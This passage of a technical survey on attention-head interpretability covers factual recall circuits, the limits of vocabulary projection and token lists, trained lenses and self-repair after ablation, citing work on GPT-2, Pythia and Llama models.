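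The heads do more than copy the top token from the subject's position. When they extracted the answer, its average rank in the subject's own token list was about 1,000, though a few answers very far down the list could account for much of that average. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an earlier version of the subject's vectors.

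They then checked whether the heads' weights contain the answer, using the table of token-to-token scores from Dar and colleagues. For 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten tokens for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads accounted for these matches. The usual view was that feed-forward blocks store facts, so finding any in attention weights was surprising. Random tokens would rarely match, but a head that promotes the same few countries for every name could match some answers without storing the fact. In most extractions, no head had the answer in its top ten, which suggests that heads usually rely on information that enrichment has added.

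### Adding the subject to the relation

According to Geva and colleagues, the last position uses the relation as a query that picks the right attribute from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked for heads that work this way and found only a handful, all related to countries. They argue that some components promote tokens suggested by the subject, others promote tokens suggested by the relation, and the right answer scores highest because both promote it.

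The study tested Pythia-2.8b on 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering ten relations. It split each head's direct contribution to the correct answer between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. A head counts as a subject head if the subject's share is more than ten times the relation's, averaged over prompts with the same relation. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads are in between. Among the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37 per cent were subject heads, 33 per cent relation heads and 30 per cent mixed heads.

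Subject heads write much the same tokens whatever the prompt asks. Head 22.17 (head 17 in layer 22) attends strongly to "Michael Jordan" and promotes "basketball" and "NBA", even when the prompt asks for his country. Head 21.9 covers a wider range of subjects. It promotes "tennis" when given the enriched vector for Roger Federer, "soccer" for David Beckham, and "fight" for the Colosseum.

Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and promote things one can play, including football, tennis, chess and the guitar. Their output depends little on who the athlete is. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between sports prompts about different people did not reduce performance on average. The feed-forward blocks at the last position also promote answers of the right type. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", their top tokens include "Niger" and "Burk", the start of "Burkina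 Faso".

The model's output reflects both influences. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, "France" comes first, followed by "Belgium", a wrong country, and "Paris", which fits the subject but isn't a country. Two heads in Katz and Belinkov's example seem to work in a similar way. One promotes Japanese words and the other promotes cities, and together they promote "Tokyo".

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that classifies numbers by whether they are divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 9 and −1.5 for 7. It is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither component tests for divisibility by 6 on its own.

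### A sum within one head

Mixed heads do some of this addition themselves. Chughtai and colleagues give these figures for head 22.15 on the Michael Jordan prompt:

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

(The subject's figure for "games" comes from subtracting the relation's share from the total. The other rows don't add up exactly because other positions contribute a little.)

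From the relation's share alone, "games" would lead "basketball" by 0.056. The subject adds more to "basketball", which gives it a lead of 0.073. A logit lead of that size raises the odds of "basketball" over "games" by only 8 per cent, so other components must contribute for the model to give "basketball" a high probability.

Some of the relation's share may also come from the subject, if earlier heads have copied information about Michael Jordan to the words "plays the sport of". To test this, Chughtai and colleagues blocked most of the relation's tokens from attending to the subject. For Tom Brady, "football" fell from first to tenth in the relation's list for head 22.15, as expected if the subject contributes to the relation's share, but for Michael Jordan, "basketball" rose from second to first.

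Over 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer fell by 167 places on average. But one combination, in which the answer already ranked below 22,000th place, accounts for 2,860 of the net total of 3,013 places. The average drop across the other 17 is only about nine places, so this test is weaker evidence than the overall average suggests.

The effect was clearer in Pythia-6.9B. Head 26.6 attends only to the relation, yet it promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. So the position a head attends to isn't always where the information entered the model.

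### How much each part contributes

Leaving out several components that lower the answer's score, subject heads supply 18 per cent of the correct answer's logit in Pythia-2.8b, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and feed-forward blocks 30 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct effect while leaving its effect on later components unchanged. These are the increases in loss for three of the relations:

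| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | Feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

They conclude that removing any group does significant harm for every relation, but an increase of 11 or 17 per cent is small compared with the others. How much each group matters depends heavily on the question.

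Relation heads matter a lot for countries even though they don't favour the right one. This is likely because the loss depends on all tokens, and without these heads "Paris" becomes more probable relative to "France". Comparing only "France" with "Germany" would miss this contribution.

The study is small, and most of its answers are common words in clear categories. Chughtai and colleagues found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but they consider the exact boundaries between these types somewhat arbitrary.

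### Recall in newer models

Subject enrichment may work differently in some newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that, in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than feed-forward blocks do, whereas feed-forward blocks contributed most in GPT-2 XL. Blocking the output of attention and feed-forward blocks separately supported the Qwen result. An account of recall in Qwen may therefore have to explain the heads that build the subject's representation as well as the later heads that read from it.

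Later heads still seem to matter in large models, since Llama-3.1 70B became much worse at naming capitals when Elhelo and Geva removed its capital heads. This shows that the model depends on some of these heads, but not whether they extract the answer or add up evidence for it.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

A false statement in the prompt gives the model another possible answer. Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as one that gives London as the capital of Poland. Pythia-1.4b answered with the capital from the prompt 26 per cent of the time and the memorised one 43 per cent. It gave the memorised capital more often when the country appeared often in the training data, and larger models relied more on memory.

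Reversing head 15.7 worked on the full set of prompts, as it had on the tuning prompts, raising the share of answers taken from the prompt to 86.2 per cent and cutting memorised answers to 4 per cent. How common the country was also no longer had an effect. But a negative factor makes the head suppress whatever it used to promote, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head. Scaling the head up raised memorised answers only to 50 per cent.

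Yu and colleagues call 15.7 a memory head, but its role seems narrower. The singular vectors of its OV matrix give mostly geographical words. On CounterFact, which covers many subjects, the same scaling reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues found another head with a similar effect on capitals but no clear list of tokens, so a head doesn't need a readable list to have this kind of influence.

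Ortu and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B with prompts like "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They concluded that certain heads help the model give the true answer by suppressing the false one. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* repeated this work in July 2025. In GPT-2, a tenfold increase in the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. Strengthening random heads in the same layers did not have this effect.

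The replication then replaced the false statements with true ones. Strengthening the heads by a factor of 10 reduced correct answers to less than 70 per cent in both models, though it should have made little difference if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. Pythia-6.9B often answered "the" or "also". The heads evidently suppress repetition of the stated answer whether or not it is true, which agrees with the copy suppression already found in head 10.7.

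Many of the gains in GPT-2 also involved little recall. In 62 per cent of its prompts, the subject contains the right answer, as when the question is who developed the "Apple A5" and the answer is Apple. With the factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71 per cent of these prompts but only 23 per cent of the rest. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening the heads raised true answers from about 30 to 40 per cent on prompts whose subject doesn't contain the answer, so that model seems to recall more than GPT-2 does.

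Rewording the prompt also had a large effect. When the false statement began "Consider Australia. It ..." and the final sentence kept its usual form, GPT-2 gave 2,186 true answers instead of 412, with no heads modified. Counts like these therefore depend on how much the wording increases copying as well as on how well the model recalls facts.

These results leave open what Yu and colleagues' head 15.7 does, because the replication didn't test their model. The replication also changed attention to one position, whereas Yu and colleagues appear to have scaled the head at every position. In both studies, a head's effect depends on the topic. In Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 favours the false answer when the answers are places and the true answer when they are languages. These effects nearly cancel in an average over all topics, so the head would look unimportant.

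### Finding routes in a single pass

Tracing a route with interventions requires many runs of the model and carefully chosen prompts. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) describes a method that needs one run and works for any prediction. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are residual stream vectors. Each edge is something the model adds to a vector, such as one source position's contribution through one head, $A_{ij}x_jW_VW_O$.

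Suppose a vector $y$ is the sum of $z_1, \dots, z_m$. The method measures how close each $z_k$ is to the sum:

$$p_k = \max\left(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_k \rVert_1\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The importance of an edge is its $p_k$ divided by the total for all the edges into that node. Starting from the final vector at the position that makes the prediction, the algorithm keeps the edges above a threshold, then does the same for the nodes they come from, and continues down to the input.

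For example, the vectors (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) add up to (3, 2). Their $p_k$ values are 3, 2 and 0, so their importances are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third vector gets zero importance, although removing it would change the sum to (4, 1). A head that mainly cancels something could therefore be left out of the graph.

On 50 prompts from the Mary-and-John task, the method took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. Its graphs for GPT-2 small contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, plus others that are active on almost any text. Comparing these graphs with graphs for sentences that contain three different names removed the general heads.

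The importance of an edge doesn't depend on the unembedding, so finding which token the edge promotes takes a separate step. The calculation also holds attention weights fixed, so it doesn't show why a head attended to a position.

Ferrando and Voita carried out both steps for Llama 2-7B. They compared the importance of its heads on general web text, code, arithmetic and several languages. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary text, and different heads stood out for code and for languages other than English. To read some of these heads, they projected the singular vectors of the OV matrices onto the vocabulary:

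| Head | Where it is important | Tokens from its singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 19.17 | Code | "return", "returns", "function", "junit" |
| 17.25 | Code | "iOS", "Xcode", "Java", "JVM", "filename" |
| 23.6 | Languages other than English | Pieces of Russian, Chinese and Italian words |
| 13.17 | Languages other than English | "Sydney", "Queensland", "Indones", "Philipp" |

For the first three heads, the tokens fit the texts where the head is important. The tokens for head 13.17 are mostly about places, and many are English, so we couldn't tell from them alone that the head matters most for non-English text. Ferrando and Voita did not ablate these heads, so it is unclear how much the model's predictions on code or non-English text depend on them.

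*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive program that uses this method to display the important routes for a chosen prediction. Clicking on an attention edge shows which head is mainly responsible for it and how important the other heads are. Selecting a head shows its attention pattern, the contribution from each source position, and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. Unlike Katz and Belinkov's flow graph, which keeps every head, the program first narrows the view to components that contribute substantially to the prediction.

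The program supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models. Tufanov and colleagues tested it with models of up to 30 billion parameters. It runs on a single machine, so it may not work with models that need several. They suggest using it to check, for example, whether a model calculates an answer or recalls it from memory. The program only displays routes and token lists, so confirming such a hypothesis would still require an intervention.

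## When does a list of tokens misrepresent what a head does?

A head's list of tokens shows what its output would do if it went straight to the unembedding $U$. In a deep model, later heads may use that output for something unrelated to the next word, or remove it before it reaches the unembedding. Early layers may also write in directions that $U$ doesn't translate well into tokens. Some lists also look meaningful by chance.

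### Output that later heads use

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can use what an earlier head wrote. In query composition, the earlier output changes the later head's queries. In GPT-2 small, for example, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". In key composition, the earlier output changes the keys those queries are compared with, as when a previous-token head lets an induction head attend to the right position. In value composition, it changes the information the later head moves. For example, one head can copy information about Michael Jordan to the words "plays the sport of", and another can move it from there to the end of the prompt.

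With value composition, the two heads together act like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Using primes for the earlier head, the virtual head has the attention pattern and OV matrix

$$AA' \qquad\text{and}\qquad W'_VW'_O\,W_VW_O$$

If both heads attend one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may do this instead. Query and key composition can't be reduced to a single head in this way, because they change the attention pattern.

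GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible virtual heads built from two real ones, one for each pair of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues tested how much virtual heads matter in a two-layer toy model by running it several times with the attention weights frozen. In the first run they saved every head's output but added nothing to the residual stream, which gives the loss without any heads. In the second they added the outputs saved from the first, so each head contributed only what it had read directly from the embeddings. A third run also included what heads had read from other heads. The virtual heads made little difference to the loss, though Elhage and colleagues expect them to matter more in larger models. The test doesn't cover query and key composition, because the attention weights stay fixed.

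A list of tokens can mislead most when a head's output is used for key composition. Suppose a previous-token head processes "The cat sat". At "sat", it attends to "cat" and writes a vector $h'$. This vector is mainly used later, when "cat" occurs again and an induction head uses $h'$ in the key at "sat" to attend to that position. Projecting $h'$ onto the vocabulary instead gives scores for the word after "sat". Some tokens will always be at the top of the list, because $h'$ has a dot product with every unembedding vector. If the head copies what it attends to, "cat" may come first, and we might wrongly conclude that the head predicts "The cat sat cat".

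We can get a more relevant list by passing $h'$ through the induction head's QK matrix. For every token $t$, compute

$$e_t\,W_QW_K^\top\,h'^\top$$

A high score means that the induction head will tend to attend to "sat" when the current token is $t$. The top token should be "cat". This is a list of tokens too, but they are tokens from which the later head would attend to this position, rather than predictions of the next word. (In GPT-2 small, the first feed-forward block's output would be a better choice than the raw embedding $e_t$.)

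Value composition can also give a head two different lists, one for its direct effect and one for its effect through a later head. In the toy model with three coordinates, suppose an early head writes (0, 0, 1) at "Japan". Its direct scores are 1 for "city" and 0 for "Tokyo", "Paris" and "the", and they affect only the prediction of the word after "Japan". Suppose also that a later head at the end of the prompt attends to "Japan" with weight 0.5, and its OV matrix turns (0, 0, 1) into (2, 2, 0). The later head then adds (1, 1, 0) at the final position, which raises "Tokyo" by 2, lowers "the" by 1, and leaves "Paris" and "city" unchanged. The early head therefore helps the model answer "Tokyo", although its direct score for "Tokyo" is 0.

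### Projecting along the path

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) raise a general objection to vocabulary projection in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They argue that if a component acts mainly through later components, multiplying its output by the unembedding picks up a side effect and produces an "illusory" interpretation. They say that many studies still use the method with "justification only based on plausibility of the results".

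Huang and colleagues instead find the path through the heads first. They translate a trained GPT-2-style model into a variant of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation selects positions, another averages the values at those positions, and a third transforms each position separately. The translated program has a separate variable for every path through the heads. They then remove as many lines as they can while the program still gives the same predictions as the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent token in a sequence, this reduces the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

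One example is a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained to copy a sequence in which no token occurs twice. In the program extracted from it, the first head acts as a previous-token head and the second as an induction head. The final scores come only from what the second head retrieves and from a constant that favours ending the sequence. The program omits the first head's direct route to the unembedding, so any list of tokens obtained through that route would describe something the model doesn't need for this task.

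Huang and colleagues use a path-based projection to interpret feed-forward blocks that don't match any simple operation. If a block affects the prediction only through a later head, they multiply its output by that head's OV matrix before applying $U$. If the path ends in an attention score, they calculate which pairs of inputs the head will match. The projection can be wrong when a path goes through another feed-forward block after a head has mixed several positions, because applying the block to a mixture of inputs doesn't give the same result as applying it to each input and then mixing the outputs. Their program warns users when this happens.

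The same arithmetic works for a head's output, but Huang and colleagues demonstrate the projection only for feed-forward blocks in small models trained on single tasks. They also need to replace each layer normalisation with a linear operation. On eight algorithmic tasks, some models could handle inputs longer than those seen in training, and the replacement worked for those models on all eight. Programs could be extracted for 9 of 14 formal languages. The models that failed on longer inputs could not be reduced to short programs. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that an entire language model could be reduced this way, though parts of one might be.

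They also don't measure how often published token lists are wrong. The objection is much weaker for heads near the end of a model, because they have few later components to act through. Path patching had already shown that the name movers in GPT-2 small have a large effect on the final residual stream. For a head in layer 2, someone would have to show that the direct route matters before treating the head's top tokens as its function.

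### Finding the signals between heads

A language model has too many possible paths to follow by hand, so an alternative is to start from a later head and look for the part of its input that determines where it attends. *Talking Heads* (2024), by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, does this by splitting heads' weight matrices with the singular value decomposition. It finds that some heads communicate through only a few directions of the residual stream, and that the weights alone are enough to predict which heads interact. In GPT-2, one such channel has three dimensions and represents an item's place in a list. A list of promoted tokens is unlikely to reveal this signal, because "third in the list" isn't a token. When a prompt contains many items, their representations crowd together in this small space and the model has trouble retrieving the right one. Changing the channel often improved accuracy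 on a list-recall task by more than 20 per cent.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, find such signals separately for each prompt. They apply the decomposition to a head's QK matrix, which splits each attention score into 64 terms:

$$x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\,(x_i \cdot a_m)(x_j \cdot b_m)$$

Franco and Crovella include the biases by adding a coordinate to each vector. Usually a few terms are large and positive, and the rest nearly cancel out. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. For example, if the terms were 12, 7, 3, 2, −1, −2 and −2, the last five would add up to zero, so only 12 and 7 would remain. The directions $a_m$ and $b_m$ for the remaining terms define the signal.

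On 256 sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 small's heads typically used 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. They used similarly few on general text. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one. A head that detects repeated tokens used many, as expected if it has to compare whole words.

Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head had written in a later head's signal directions. Without the selection of terms, so many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name mover 10.0 that the known connections weren't visible, but S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out once they applied it. They worked backwards from the three name movers in this way to build a graph of connections between heads, then kept only the most frequent connections. Wang and colleagues had identified 52 per cent of the heads in the resulting graph, which contained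 69 per cent of the heads on their list. The other heads in the graph could be false alarms or heads that the earlier study missed. One of them, 2.8, attends to the verb and sends information to 4.11 and 8.6.

The signals also affect the answer. Franco and Crovella subtracted individual signals from the residual stream and measured how far the correct name led the other one. With some exceptions, removing a signal reduced the lead and doubling it increased the lead. The edits were very small. When they changed only the input to one later head, the edited vector usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original, and its length typically changed by less than 1 per cent.

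A signal can't always be put into words. For example, Franco and Crovella found that the strength of the signal name mover 9.9 uses to find a name clearly separates names from other words in their prompts. They looked at which positions carry the signal, without projecting it to tokens.

The method covers only effects on attention, so it misses value composition. It also leaves out feed-forward blocks, attention to the first token, and heads that don't put more than half of their attention on one position. It traces only positive contributions, although Franco and Crovella observed that strongly negative ones help determine when a head does not attend to a position.

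### Output that later heads remove

Everything a head writes stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components cancel what earlier ones wrote, and noted as evidence that some neurons write almost the reverse of the direction they read. Removing information that later layers no longer need would free space in the residual stream, which is scarce. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the first half of a 50-layer model has 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to hold their output.

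Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this in GELU-4L. It is a four-layer model with eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and its training data was mostly web text with some Python code. To track what happens to a head's output $b$, they calculated how much of it is present in another vector $a$:

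$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a head writes (2, 0) and the residual stream is then (2, 5). The ratio is 1, so the head's output is fully present. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the residual stream becomes (0.2, 6) and the ratio falls to 0.1. The later head's ratio is −0.9, so it removed 90 per cent of the first head's output.

In GELU-4L, the ratio of head L0H2's output remaining in the residual stream to what it originally wrote (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero) was about 1 through layer 1 and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed 90.7 per cent of its output in the median case. In at least a quarter of cases, they wrote more in the opposite direction than L0H2 had written.

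These heads might have written in that direction whatever L0H2 did. To check, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input the six heads use to compute their value vectors, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after layer 2's heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the removal depends on the six heads reading L0H2's output. This dependence is value composition with a negative sign. The experiments don't identify what uses L0H2's output before the six heads remove it, so they don't show that the purpose is to free up space.

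Removal makes direct logit attribution easy to misread because the method counts the outputs of L0H2 and the six later heads as separate contributions. Suppose L0H2 raises one token's logit by 2 relative to another's, and the later heads remove 90 per cent of that. Attribution assigns 2 to L0H2 and −1.8 to the six heads combined. Both figures are correct parts of the sum, but we could easily conclude that one head promotes the token and six suppress it, when together they contribute only 0.2.

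Janiak and colleagues measured this on 30 text samples, comparing the model's two most probable tokens at every position. For the six heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The correlation between L0H2's contribution and that of the six heads was −0.70, and the fitted line implied that the later heads cancel about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent effect.

Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts to make direct logit attribution give misleading results for L0H2, a head in GELU-4L. They looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently line up with the head's output, and chose " bottom", " State", " Church" and a double underscore. Each prompt made one of these the model's natural prediction. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which GELU-4L continues with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 helps "bottom" beat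 "top". But when they replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts, its apparent contribution hardly changed. The same replacement strongly affected the four other heads with the largest contributions on each prompt.

L0H2 evidently isn't using the sentence about the cupboard to choose "bottom", but the experiment doesn't show that removal by later heads caused the misleading result. A head that writes nearly the same vector whatever the text would produce the same result even if no later head removed anything. Subtracting the head's average output before projecting it would correct for such a constant. To account for removal, one has to add the part of the later heads' output that depends on the first head, as Janiak and colleagues did. They recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that such effects average out, and patching activations to include indirect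 effects. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, and they don't claim to know how common removal is elsewhere.

### Early layers and trained lenses

The token lists for heads in the first few layers of GPT-2 often seem unrelated to the text. This may be because only later components use these heads' outputs. Another possible reason is that those layers represent words in different directions from the ones $U$ reads, in which case a suitable translation could make the lists readable.

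Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) trained such translations in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer $\ell$, the tuned lens adds a learned matrix $B_\ell$ and a learned vector $c_\ell$ to the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LN}_f(z_i^\ell B_\ell + c_\ell)\,U$$

Training adjusts $B_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's own final probabilities as closely as possible. The lens predicts the final output better than the logit lens does, and it works on some models where the logit lens does poorly. Belrose and colleagues designed it for the whole residual stream. One could multiply a single head's output by $B_\ell$, but the training does not test whether the translation is accurate for that output alone.

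*Attention Lens* (2023), by Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, trains a separate linear map from each head's output to the vocabulary, using the model's final prediction as the target. The resulting token lists suggest that heads have specialised roles, but the training target makes the lists hard to interpret.

A previous-token head at "York" in "New York" writes that the previous token was "New". A lens trained to match the model's predictions can learn that "City" and "Times" are likely when the head writes this, and put them at the top of the head's list. That list would look much better than one containing "New", but the head may have supplied only "New", while other components predicted the next token. In that case, the lens itself has learned the association. It has plenty of capacity for this, since a linear map from a head's 64 dimensions to GPT-2's vocabulary has about 3.2 million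 parameters.

The same concern applies to probing, where researchers train a small classifier to detect information in a model's internal vectors. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists probing and vocabulary projection as separate methods, but a trained lens is partly both. It can show that a head's output contains enough information to predict "City", but does not show that the head makes the model predict it.

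Both lenses are trained on the model's own predictions, so they at least don't learn correct answers that the model would get wrong. Belrose and colleagues also intervened on the directions that mattered most to their lens and found that these tended to matter to the model too. A similar test for a head is to ablate it and see whether the tokens at the top of the lens's list for that head become less likely. If they don't, the lens may have supplied them. A drop shows that the head is involved, though perhaps only by influencing where a later head attends.

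### Lists that are coherent by chance

A list of ten related words is weaker evidence than ten independent matches would be, because related words tend to get similar scores. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a direction that gives "January" a high score will probably do the same for "March" and "October". One accidental alignment can therefore fill much of the list with months.

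The number of lists also matters, because some meaningless lists look coherent by chance. Suppose 5 per cent do. If we read one list for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and all of them were meaningless, we would expect about seven to look coherent. If we instead read both ends of the list for each head's 64 singular vectors, there would be 18,432 lists, and we would expect more than 900 to look coherent. A paper that shows only its five best examples can't rule out chance, however convincing they are.

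A basic control is to project random vectors of the same size through the same unembedding. This keeps the similarities between words but removes anything the head has learned. For a method based on weights, the control can be random matrices or an untrained model. Elhage and colleagues checked that randomly initialised heads had roughly the distribution of eigenvalues that theory predicts for random matrices. The mostly positive eigenvalues of their trained copying heads therefore aren't a by-product of multiplying the matrices.

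Beating a random matrix shows only that training gave the head some structure. Janiak and colleagues used a stricter control, which keeps the trained head but changes the input text. L0H2 would easily pass a comparison with random vectors because its output lines up with "bottom", but its apparent preference for "bottom" is the same on unrelated text.

When a label depends on human judgement, the rater should see lists from real heads mixed with control lists, without knowing which are which. The share of control lists in which the rater finds a pattern is the false alarm rate. The same test would be useful for language models that label heads, since GPT-4o sometimes described patterns that Elhelo and Geva's human raters couldn't see.

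One can also retrain the model from a different random starting point. Huang and colleagues trained ten models this way for each of eight tasks. For the task of finding the most frequent token, pruning left seven different networks of connections among the ten models, but all ten gave the same program, so the interpretation is unlikely to depend on an accident in one network. Retraining a large language model ten times would be far too expensive, however.

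Controls don't catch mistakes in the calculation itself. To measure composition between two heads, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices, divided the size of the product by the sizes of the originals, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their published diagram, only one first-layer head appeared to have a significant connection to the second layer. They later found that a software bug had made them calculate a different quantity, which responded strongly to the connection between previous-token and induction heads and filtered out others. The corrected diagram still showed that connection, but it showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

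## What is missed when heads are read one at a time?

A token list can describe a head correctly and still be a poor guide to how removing the head would affect the model. When researchers remove a head, later components often change their output in ways that partly compensate. Other heads may do the same job or push the same score in the opposite direction, and some behaviours may depend on several heads without being obvious in any one of them.

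### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure how much later components compensate for an ablated head with

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's final logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablation removes all of it. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60 per cent of the head's lost contribution.

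Self-repair is a net figure. If components that depended on the head's output lose 0.4 and others gain 0.7, self-repair is 0.3. A value near zero therefore doesn't show that the ablation had no effect on the later layers.

Wang and colleagues saw self-repair in GPT-2 small after removing the name movers, and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

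"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 CounterFact prompts and ablated one whole attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also break later components. When attention layer 18 was ablated in one example, attention layer 20 increased its contribution to the answer, and feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

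At layer 23 of 32, the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the damage it repaired.

### Partial, noisy repair

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of its training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. The model showed self-repair for many heads in the later layers, as did other models, including GPT-2, other sizes of Pythia, and Llama-7B. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the correct token's logit slightly on average.

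Repair varies a lot around these averages. In Pythia-410M, the repair after ablating a single head ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. For head 20.14 in the same model, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in the logit when the head was ablated. The results for individual heads were therefore not much cleaner than those for whole layers.

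Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. This is surprising because attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel in Pythia models, so no block comes after those heads. Only the final normalisation does. If $S$ is its divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor afterwards, then for such a head

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

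Deleting a head usually lowers the divisor, as in the "Tokyo" example, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the divisor falls by about 2 per cent so that $S/S' = 1.02$, and the head contributed 0.5. The first term is then 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. The difference of 0.29 is self-repair that comes from the change in scale, without any other component replacing the head's contribution.

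On the 2 per cent of tokens where a head contributed most, normalisation made up for an average of about 30 per cent of the head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda limited each share to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging, and regard the result as a rough indication. They also describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5, total self-repair is 0.3 and normalisation supplies 0.15 of that repair, then normalisation makes up for 30 per cent of the direct effect but accounts for 50 per cent of the self-repair.

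Some of the remaining repair comes from a few feed-forward neurons that counteract the head when it is present and stop when it is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the most repair.

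### Which components make up the loss?

*Copy Suppression* divides the repair between individual heads on the Mary-and-John task. After ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers, it compares each later head's contribution to the lead of the correct name before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The head's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

A head that goes from −1.0 to −0.4 counts as much as one that goes from 0 to 0.6. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have less to suppress with the name movers gone, and they account for 39 per cent of the total.

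The backup heads have no large negative effect in the ordinary run but start to promote the name after the ablation. The study also found that the name's unembedding direction in the residual stream had little effect on self-repair, so the signal that triggers the backup heads may not appear in a token list.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, extend this accounting to larger models. They ablate heads that retrieve the correct name and write the fall in its lead as

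$$H = D - R - B - N$$

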